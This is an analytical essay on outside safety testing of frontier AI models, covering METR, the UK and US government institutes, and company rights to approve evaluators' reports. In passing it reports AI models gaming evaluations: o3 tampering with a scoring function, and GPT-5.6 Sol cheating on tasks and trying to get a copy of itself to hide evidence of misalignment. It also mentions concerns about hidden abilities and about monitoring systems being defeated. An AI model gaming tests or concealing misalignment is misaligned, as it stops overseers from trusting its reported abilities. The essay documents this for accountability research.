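The staff member's best argument was that much useful work takes little labour. METR could comment on a company's safety policy or its plans for testing, go through a checklist of good practice, or place one employee inside the company to watch how it worked. If a company feared being blamed when METR ran out of time, the staff member suggested a public statement that the company had done its part and the missing evaluations were METR's fault.

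In 2024, a commenter on the AI Lab Watch post reported having asked someone at a leading developer about outside evaluators. The answer was roughly that the evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. That may well have been true, since the company's staff had built the models. But it doesn't fully justify keeping outsiders away, because speed and skill don't make a company impartial about its own product.

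Another commenter, who was bound by a confidentiality agreement, explained why working with METR had taken Anthropic so much effort. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, which made it hard to keep one available for testing, and both organisations kept changing their contact people. These problems sound temporary, and the commenter thought that once a company had set up access, sharing a model was as easy as clicking a button. Someone from SecureBio wrote that the organisation would like to test models for biological risks before release, but that this was up to the companies.

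The Anthropic employee was probably right that nobody in 2024 could have carried out a full audit, with a published standard and a verdict. But evaluators learn to do audits by doing them, and for that they need access. METR had the stronger argument about smaller jobs. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and had found several new weaknesses. This doesn't prove that METR could have done the same in 2024, when it had less money, but the work took little staff time.

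The false impression may also have made the shortage worse. A donor or researcher who thinks METR already watches every company has less reason to fund or start another evaluator.

METR's rules limit what its staff can say about AI companies, so the public can't count on them for a warning. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026), which sets out part of these rules, includes an instruction to base any comments about AI companies strictly on public information. Companies would be unlikely to let METR in without some such rule, and METR can still publish official reports. But an employee who learned something alarming inside a company would have to keep it out of conversation, so it is little reassurance that people at METR seem relaxed.

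### Who was responsible for the false impression

OpenAI deserves credit for the caveats in its system card. Few of the companies in the older cases were as frank about the weaknesses of a check they were publicising.

However, these caveats addressed the quality of the test, not the belief about ARC's arrangement with OpenAI that METR later tried to dispel. A reader could accept that ARC's experiments were preliminary and still assume that ARC would raise the alarm if they went badly. OpenAI knew that ARC had no right to do so but didn't mention it, although one sentence would have been enough. The omission made the tests look more like supervision. It was misleading, though there is no sign that OpenAI intended it to be.

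There is less evidence about what Anthropic told the public in 2023, so its share of the responsibility is harder to judge. An Anthropic employee cited METR's correction accurately in 2024, even if the employee's conclusion was too convenient.

ARC Evals also knew the terms. It was candid about the science from the start, but it didn't explain publicly until 2024 that the tests had not been oversight. When Asterisk's interviewer asked about telling a company not to release a model, Barnes replied that her team was still working out how this would go as it drafted safety standards, then turned to the standards themselves. She could have said more bluntly that the team had no such power. On its early home page, METR had written that safety standards could "reassure those outside the company", but added that it wasn't sure it would set any. Readers understandably confused the role the team hoped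 to have with its actual role.

The confidentiality agreements may have made ARC Evals cautious about describing them. But METR described their main effect in 2024, so it could probably have done so earlier. It also stood to gain from the confusion, since a reputation for overseeing leading companies helps an evaluator attract donors and staff.

Journalists and readers are less to blame. Some of those who got it wrong followed AI safety closely, and even a careful reader of the system card's passage on ARC would not have learned that ARC had no right to publish.

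## Government institutes and other testers, and how companies have reported their work

METR's correction was about private tests, but over the same period the leading developers also promised governments that outsiders would examine their models. They did so at the White House in July 2023 and at summits at Bletchley Park, England, that November and in Seoul in May 2024. All of these promises were voluntary, and they were looser on outside testing than people tend to remember.

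### The voluntary promises

The companies committed at the White House to "external red-teaming" in areas such as misuse, societal risks and national security. The blog AI Lab Watch explained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that red teaming generally meant several specialists probing a model for about ten hours each, whereas an evaluation team brings tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing. A company could therefore meet its White House commitment by giving a few biologists access to the model for a day or two.

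Accounts of the Bletchley summit differ on what the companies agreed to. The British government had just set up its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing new models. In a later post, UK AISI wrote that they had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". Politico and British government press releases went further and reported that the companies had committed to share models before release.

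AI Lab Watch suspected that these reports were mistaken, because the summit session they seemed to come from had produced no specific commitments. It found it puzzling that the companies hadn't cleared this up. One possible reason is that the mistake made them look good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did tell Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although Politico may have taken the remark out of context.

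In Seoul, the companies wrote that they should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and gave independent evaluators and their home governments as examples of who might do the external ones. A company that allowed no outside evaluation could say that it had no external results to consider. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks. This promise is useful because a company that had used no outside testers could keep it only by admitting that.

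### How little outside testing there was in May 2024

AI Lab Watch checked each company and found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. In that case, Google DeepMind had apparently shared two Gemini models with UK AISI and other groups that it didn't name.

Google gave the testers of Gemini 1.0 Ultra a version with its safety training and filters in place, and did not let them fine-tune it. So, as with GPT-4, the testers could have mistaken a trained refusal for an inability. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google let the testers turn the filters down or off and gave them several weeks, but they still had only black-box access. Google paid these testers, some of whom worked full-time and others one to three days a week. AI Lab Watch at first overlooked the 1.5 Pro tests and corrected its post when a reader pointed them out.

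The blog listed "currently nothing" for Anthropic and OpenAI. Each had shared a model with METR in the first half of 2023, but the blog reported no sign that METR had received special access since. Anthropic's safety policy mentioned external audits only among its "early thoughts" about a more dangerous class of models. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that independent audits before new releases were important and that it would say more later that year. According to the blog, it had apparently not done so, apart from mentioning the work on GPT-4. Meta and Microsoft described red teaming by outsiders, which the blog did not count as evaluation.

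This survey relied on public information, so it would have missed any tests that the companies kept secret. That makes it weaker evidence of how much testing took place, but it is still good evidence of what the public could know. Ten months after the companies made their White House promises, a specialist who read their documents closely could find only one case.

Four months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached similar conclusions in *Under the radar* (2024). It found that evaluations were voluntary for companies, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. It also warned that policy proposals at the time did nothing to ensure that a bad result would keep a product off the market.

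### What the institutes' agreements allow

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already publicised the early access in a message that also defended the company's safety record. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he reaffirmed a pledge to spend a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources on safety, which a former safety researcher had accused the company of not keeping. The timing suggests that OpenAI saw government testing as a way to restore trust, though it doesn't show that the offer was insincere.

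The American and British institutes worked together at first. They tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*) and then OpenAI's o1. Their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, hacking and software development. In one hacking test, the American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public competitions. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model. On the British institute's easier hacking tasks, o1 did worse than the best older model (79% against 90%).

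The institutes also explained why these numbers might be too low. The version they tested had trouble using tools, so they rewrote their prompts and added ways to recover from errors. Their time was limited, and they expected real users to find techniques they had missed. The version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The report includes these details in the testers' own words alongside the scores, which makes it much more informative than a sentence in a system card.

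In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It later renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and officials from across the government can take part. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, which addresses the problem that Gemini 1.0 Ultra's testers had.

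These are better conditions than any private evaluator had in 2023, but the public learns little from the testing. NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, but it didn't list the evaluations. UK AISI publishes "a select portion" of its results and keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. Someone who finds no published report on a model therefore can't tell whether an institute tested it.

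Neither institute can stop a release. UK AISI says it is not a regulator and is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and NIST describes the changes companies make as a result as "voluntary product improvements". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out that CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. A future administration could presumably close it. The same article reported that every major US frontier lab was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

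### Disclaimers and announcements

The institutes have cautioned against treating their tests as proof of safety. UK AISI wrote in February 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It later said the science was too young for evaluations to act as a "certification". In the o1 report, the two institutes warned readers not to take the results as indicating whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

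In one loose phrase, the British document calls the institute "a supplementary layer of oversight", although the institute had no right to see any model and no power over what happened after testing. Someone who wanted to believe that the British government was supervising AI companies could have quoted the phrase.

OpenAI's claims about the institutes are mostly modest. OpenAI wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing by CAISI and UK AISI had "led to concrete improvements in our systems", including in safeguards against biological misuse. This describes what OpenAI did with the findings and is compatible with every disclaimer above. It would be more useful if OpenAI had said which weaknesses the institutes found and which remained.

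OpenAI was vaguer about outside testing in June 2026, when it announced a new family of models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against its own safeguards. It also says that "third-party testers" carried out extensive red teaming, but does not say who they were or how long they had.

Politicians oversell the tests as well. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations" of the latest models "to help keep people safe", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

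### Losing access in September 2026

In the month before Narayan spoke, Britain's access had looked much less secure. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He pointed out that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

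The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that these included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the companies launched on 22 September. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

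So a foreign government could interrupt the work of what Business Standard called the world's best-funded state AI body just by asking. The arrangement was voluntary, so the companies didn't have to break any agreement. Narayan, the minister, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Because UK AISI doesn't publish a result for every model, the public would have had trouble noticing the gap. People learned of it from a letter to Parliament and a leak to Politico.

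### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

CAISI can't block a model, but the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 looked a lot like a government approval. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), says companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". Another firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), quotes a clause that bars reading those provisions as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

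That same month, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which essentially forced the company to withdraw them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman and wanted to make sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of customers.

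Accounts differed even on how much control the government had over that group. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had approved them. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company said that the government had to clear customers first.

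CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The launch followed two days later. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had received a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

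Testing becomes approval in practice when a company believes it can't release a model until the testers are satisfied. The events of June and July come close to that. OpenAI held back a model it wanted to sell, said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", and released the model widely only after the tests. The White House was right about the law, but OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market. CAISI, which is part of that department, had no power under its agreements, but its tests mattered because of what Lutnick might do.

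However, an approval is only as informative as the standard behind it. For comparison, Techopedia reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned on 1 July after the company retrained a classifier, a filter that screens what the model does. CAISI verified that the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried the government. The check was narrow, and Anthropic disputed that the technique was serious, but people know what CAISI checked and what it found.

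Much less is known about GPT-5.6. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but didn't say what they were. The White House denied that it had given permission, so it had no decision to explain. A customer who heard "green light" might well conclude that the government had found the model safe. The public record supports only the claim that officials had tested it, mainly with security in mind, and no longer objected to its release.

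OpenAI's use of the phrase shows how a company can appear to have a government endorsement that the government says it never gave. It would be harsh to call this safety-washing, because the company disliked the process and probably meant only that the obstacle was gone.

The US administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities at the start of August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. More than a month later it still hadn't released the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Publishing the framework would help, because without the text outsiders can't tell what a company would mean by saying its model met it.

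### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A year earlier, Google had been criticised over when a tester received one of its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published a model card (its name for a system card) only weeks later. When it described outside testing, it didn't name the testers. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

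Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. It also told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first would naturally assume that UK AISI had examined the model before its release.

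The lawmakers' case that Google broke its word is stronger on openness than on testing. On testing, the Seoul text asked companies to consider outside results "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American, so it is hard to show that leaving out a British institute was a breach. Some critics thought it was an obvious breach because early access is much of the reason the institute exists. That is a good argument for a stronger promise than the one Google made. On openness, Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, but people used the model for weeks without an explanation.

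In later answers to a survey, Google reported that the deepest access it gave any outside tester was to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled "Preview 05-06". The label appears to be a date, which would mean this version came out about six weeks after the public first got the model. Google may not have regarded the first, experimental release as deployment, though most users would not have seen the difference.

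### Comparing what companies disclose

The survey was part of the AI Safety Index, a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) combines companies' own documents with their survey answers on one leading model from each of eight developers. It records who tested each model, with what access, for how long, and whether the testers could publish.

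Five of the eight developers reported some outside testing, and three of those, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, named at least one tester. Z.ai's was an academy under a Chinese government ministry. The entry for Meta and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, is "Not Mentioned", which could mean that no testing took place or that the company didn't describe it.

OpenAI disclosed the most by a wide margin. It named nine outside testers of GPT-5, and METR published a full report, although OpenAI had a say over what testers could publish from the period before release. One of the nine was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so the "external" testers differed in their ties to the company. OpenAI also reported that the outside tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, so they could still inform the public release but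 came too late to prevent harm from staff use.

xAI reported better testing conditions than OpenAI. It said testers had more than five weeks with a version that had no safety filters and no training to refuse requests, and that they finished before broad internal use. But it didn't name the testers, so nobody can check. OpenAI gave the public more useful information by naming nine testers and disclosing an awkward fact about timing. An index that scored only testing time and access would not reflect this difference.

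The method has another weakness, which is that companies answered for themselves. Future of Life Institute could record that Google's testers chose their own methods, for example, but had no independent way to check. (Google also reported that its own experts reviewed the testers' data, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the internal reports.)

Academics led from Stanford compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, release and monitor their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Much of that concerns training data and computing power, so the fall is weak evidence about outside testing specifically, but it does count against the idea that companies are steadily becoming more open. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, concentrates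 on tests of chemical and biological abilities. It lists what a developer should disclose so that an outsider can judge how rigorous a test was. It doesn't require an outside tester, so a company could comply fully while doing all the testing itself.

The table below uses the Future of Life Institute's index for the models it compared in November 2025. The last column adds what companies and governments have since made public about official testing of newer models, but this information is less complete. "None listed" means that the index mentions no such report, though one may exist elsewhere.

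| Developer and 2025 model | Testers named | Access stated | Time stated | Tester's own report published | Official testing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Early version, through an interface that kept no record of the tests | UK AISI's access began on 22 September 2025; no length given | None listed; Anthropic summarised the findings | CAISI checked a safeguard for Fable 5; UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
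| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, CAISI and UK AISI | Up to a version without refusal training or filters | Two to three weeks at most | Yes, by METR | CAISI tested GPT-5.6; UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Black-box, with safety filters off | Three to five weeks at most | None listed | UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None | Not stated | Not stated | None listed | No agreement among those CAISI has announced |
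| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Up to a version without refusal training or filters | More than five weeks at most | None listed | Agreement with CAISI since May; no named model |

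## 2025: who may approve or block an evaluator's report

OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and METR published its own findings on them the same day. METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the programs that let a model take actions. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. TechCrunch reported the short testing time under the headline *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*.

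METR's work took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. That is less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR tested earlier versions of both models, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results.

The Financial Times reported around then that some of OpenAI's testers had less than a week to test before a major launch. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a rewrite of TechCrunch's story. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This may be true, but it doesn't address METR's point that its scores were probably too low.

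The press also overstated the complaint. On 27 April, TechCrunch clarified that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time than it did for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

OpenAI summarised METR's findings in the system card, mostly fairly. It included the awkward result that o3 sometimes cheated, tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts to speed up a piece of code. It also passed on the warning that testing a finished model allows only limited assurances. It mentioned the 15 days but left out METR's opinion that this was short. METR's own report helped because it gave readers that opinion, and the card linked to it.

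METR could not rule out that o3 was hiding some of its abilities. It saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but OpenAI conceded in its summary that the signs might appear only in the model's internal reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 that summer, OpenAI let it examine the reasoning in return for a say over what METR published.

### The independence note on GPT-5

METR's GPT-5 report, published on 7 August 2025, included a "note on independence" describing the terms of its work. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, but communications staff usually look after a company's image, so their involvement invites suspicion even if they changed nothing.

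Lucas Sato, who works at METR, told readers on LessWrong what METR had taken out:

- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. That seems right, as long as readers know it isn't oversight. The note was therefore essential to the report, because without it many people would have assumed that METR could publish whatever it found.

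The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about things METR couldn't check itself. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*. Some of the missing details therefore concerned evidence METR had relied on.

In November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist about its model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had verified none of these claims and was assuming they were true.

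One entry in the summary doesn't specify who could approve or block the evaluator's report. It records only that OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's forecast of what OpenAI's models could do six months later. METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (timed by how long skilled people take) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes. It set an upper limit of 20 hours and considered even that too low to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

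The projection depended on how long OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before releasing them. METR had assumed 60 days. OpenAI then gave it confidential information that let it judge that delay better, and METR concluded that the 20-hour limit was justified. Outsiders can't check that step. METR was honest in stating that the information existed and which number it supported. Still, if the information had undermined that conclusion, METR would have had trouble explaining its alarm without revealing something OpenAI could keep secret.

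Approval also takes time. METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November and published on 19 November. METR could presumably keep working while OpenAI read the draft, but a surprising result in the last few days would have been hard to add.

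### What the contracts allow

Also on 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract, since some call the tester a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher".

A supplier may use its work for research and publication if the use is non-commercial, the supplier discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before "any publication or disclosure". All three conditions apply, so even a paper that contains no confidential information appears to need approval. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its grounds for refusing. Under them, the supplier either "retains" the right to use its work or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. A licence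 back would make sense only if OpenAI owned the work, so in some cases it apparently does.

OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models, everything they produce, and any work that the tester "created or discovered" by using them. Under this definition, if a tester finds before release that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, that finding is OpenAI's confidential information.

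A model stops being non-public when OpenAI releases it to the general public, but the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots". Outsiders often test early versions or versions without safeguards, which the public may never get. The results of those tests may be some of the most important, and they could stay confidential after the launch.

Another excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, to include anything about OpenAI's business or technology that the tester learns on the job, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by this clause would need permission even to tell the public that OpenAI could block its report. METR did publish independence notes, so either it had different terms or OpenAI consented. OpenAI published the excerpts, so outsiders can see conditions that some of its testers may not have been free to describe.

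Testers don't have to keep information confidential if it is already public, they already had it, or they rightfully got it from someone else. In one excerpt, most confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time for a frontier model, since METR's published evaluations of OpenAI's models went from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than that.

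The same excerpt lets a researcher publish results from a generally available version without approval, if the research is noncommercial. It also permits disclosures required by law or a court, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for a tester who wants to warn the public about a serious danger. The full contracts may contain one, which would have been worth publishing.

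OpenAI wrote in the accompanying post that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. METR takes no money. OpenAI's rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, a reward for a good result, but assessors may still want to be hired again.

### Are OpenAI's reasons good enough?

OpenAI sensibly argued that confidentiality lets it share more with testers. Some testers of GPT-5 saw the model's reasoning, and those working on cybersecurity and biology got versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It listed three reports published after such a review: METR's and the security firm Irregular's on GPT-5, and one on o1 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

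These examples show that OpenAI does let testers publish. METR also thought it "very reasonable" for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property. But a company could protect its secrets with a right to remove only confidential details. The published clause goes further and lets OpenAI withhold approval of the whole text.

Letting the company check a report for accuracy is useful too, since evaluators make mistakes and the company knows its own systems best. But the two may disagree about what is accurate, especially when the evaluator is judging a risk. If the company must approve the text, it can block a finding it disputes without persuading anyone that the finding is wrong.

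OpenAI has since accepted a narrower arrangement. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced terms that let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

However, the terms haven't improved steadily. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents in July and August 2026 and gave the company a 61-page report. The Straits Times reported that they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and couldn't independently disclose what it removed. Their unusually deep access, including to internal code, meant OpenAI had more to protect. But hiding the redactions protects very little, because readers can know that something is missing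 without learning what it is.

Near the top of its November 2025 post, OpenAI describes outside assessors as adding "an independent layer of evaluation". Further down, it mentions that it approves their publications, and it includes the contract language in an appendix. OpenAI volunteered all of this on one page, so it isn't deception, but a journalist in a hurry would probably quote the word "independent" and leave out the approval right.

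### GPT-5.6 Sol and "robust formal oversight"

The same approval right applied to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR both the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual guardrails), along with access to the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

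METR nevertheless concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to reach a judgement when the main test fails, but it made METR more dependent on OpenAI.

This dependence matters because, as METR wrote in a footnote to its independence note, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If the scores from OpenAI had been alarming and still secret, METR might have reached an alarming conclusion that OpenAI could stop it from publishing.

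METR warned against interpreting the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the report for confidentiality and intellectual property, but would not approve conclusions about safety. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or made any other change it considered problematic. It could also freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then.

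There is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding. It approved a report in which METR described the record cheating rate and mentioned that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A company trying to protect its image would probably have objected to both. But neither finding threatened the launch, and it is unknown how OpenAI would treat a report that did. An informal understanding would be most likely to fail in that case, because a lot of money would depend on it.

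METR defended the arrangement as "an excellent step forward" and supported trying out how third-party evaluations might work without the added friction of formal oversight. Events since April 2025 lend this argument some support. METR went from looking for signs of hidden abilities in o3's outputs to reading GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and hearing about incidents inside OpenAI. If it had insisted on full freedom to publish from the start, it might have got much less access, and OpenAI might have learned less about its own models.

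The argument weakens as the pilots continue, though. METR's team had first tested a model for OpenAI more than three years earlier. In May 2026, a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had published an assessment of four companies, including OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement, although the companies still controlled which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. So OpenAI was sometimes willing to work with METR without approving the final report.

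### How much an approval right matters

A company's right to approve an evaluator's report makes a clean report less informative, even if the company never uses that right, because readers can't be sure it would have let bad findings through unchanged. The size of this effect depends on how often companies would get bad findings softened. The following example uses invented numbers. METR reports that OpenAI's reviews did not change METR's conclusions.

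Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, so any one model has a 20% risk before testing. An evaluator tests them all with a method that catches 60% of the serious problems and never raises a false alarm. It flags 120 models and clears the other 880, including 80 that have a serious problem.

| What happens to bad findings | Models that appear clean | Those with a serious problem | Risk for a model that appears clean |
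|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes all of them | 880 | 80 | about 9% |
| The evaluator softens half until they read as clean | 940 | 140 | about 15% |
| The public hears only "it was tested" | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The last row resembles Larkfield's statement about Tern. All 1,000 models were tested, so learning that a model was tested does not change the estimate of its risk.

More generally, let *p* be the share of models with a serious problem, *d* the share of those problems that the test detects, and *s* the share of bad findings that the evaluator softens. The risk after a clean report is then

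*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *s*)).

If evaluators soften only one bad finding in ten, the risk after a clean report is about 10%, barely higher than if they were fully free to publish. An approval right that a company almost never abuses therefore makes any single report only slightly less reliable. But outsiders have no good way to estimate *s*, because they see the reports that companies approved, while a blocked report may leave no trace.

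METR's statement that it changed no conclusions is some evidence that it didn't soften them to get OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had to approve that statement too, but if METR had softened its conclusions, leaving the statement out would have been much easier than lying. Readers therefore have more reason to be suspicious of an evaluator that worked under an approval right and makes no such statement.

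### What silence means

Evaluators don't test every model, and a company with an approval right can block a report altogether. Suppose evaluators test half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to whether the models have a problem, and companies allow the clean reports and block the bad ones. If a model has no published report, outsiders don't know whether it was tested.

Of the 500 tested models, 100 have a serious problem. The test catches 60 of these, but the public hears nothing about them. It also hears nothing about the 500 untested models, another 100 of which have a serious problem. So 160 of the 560 models without a report are bad, or about 29%, compared with 20% of all 1,000 models. The lack of a report should therefore worry people slightly more than knowing nothing about a model, and they would be mistaken to take it as a good sign.

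Suppose someone publishes a list of the tested models. The 440 with clean reports still have about a 9% risk of a serious problem, and the models that aren't on the list have a 20% risk. But the 60 listed models without a report all have a serious problem. The companies can still block the reports, but readers can now tell which models they blocked them for, and that those models have a serious problem.

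In practice, a missing report on a listed model would be weaker evidence than this, because the evaluator might have run out of time or its tests might have crashed. But people would at least know to ask why there was no report.

METR's rules make such questions hard to answer. Only the researchers directly involved in testing a non-public model may know which developer it comes from, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because if they denied having access whenever they truthfully could, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had it. METR publishes a list of its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but a model's absence from the list doesn't show that METR never tested it.

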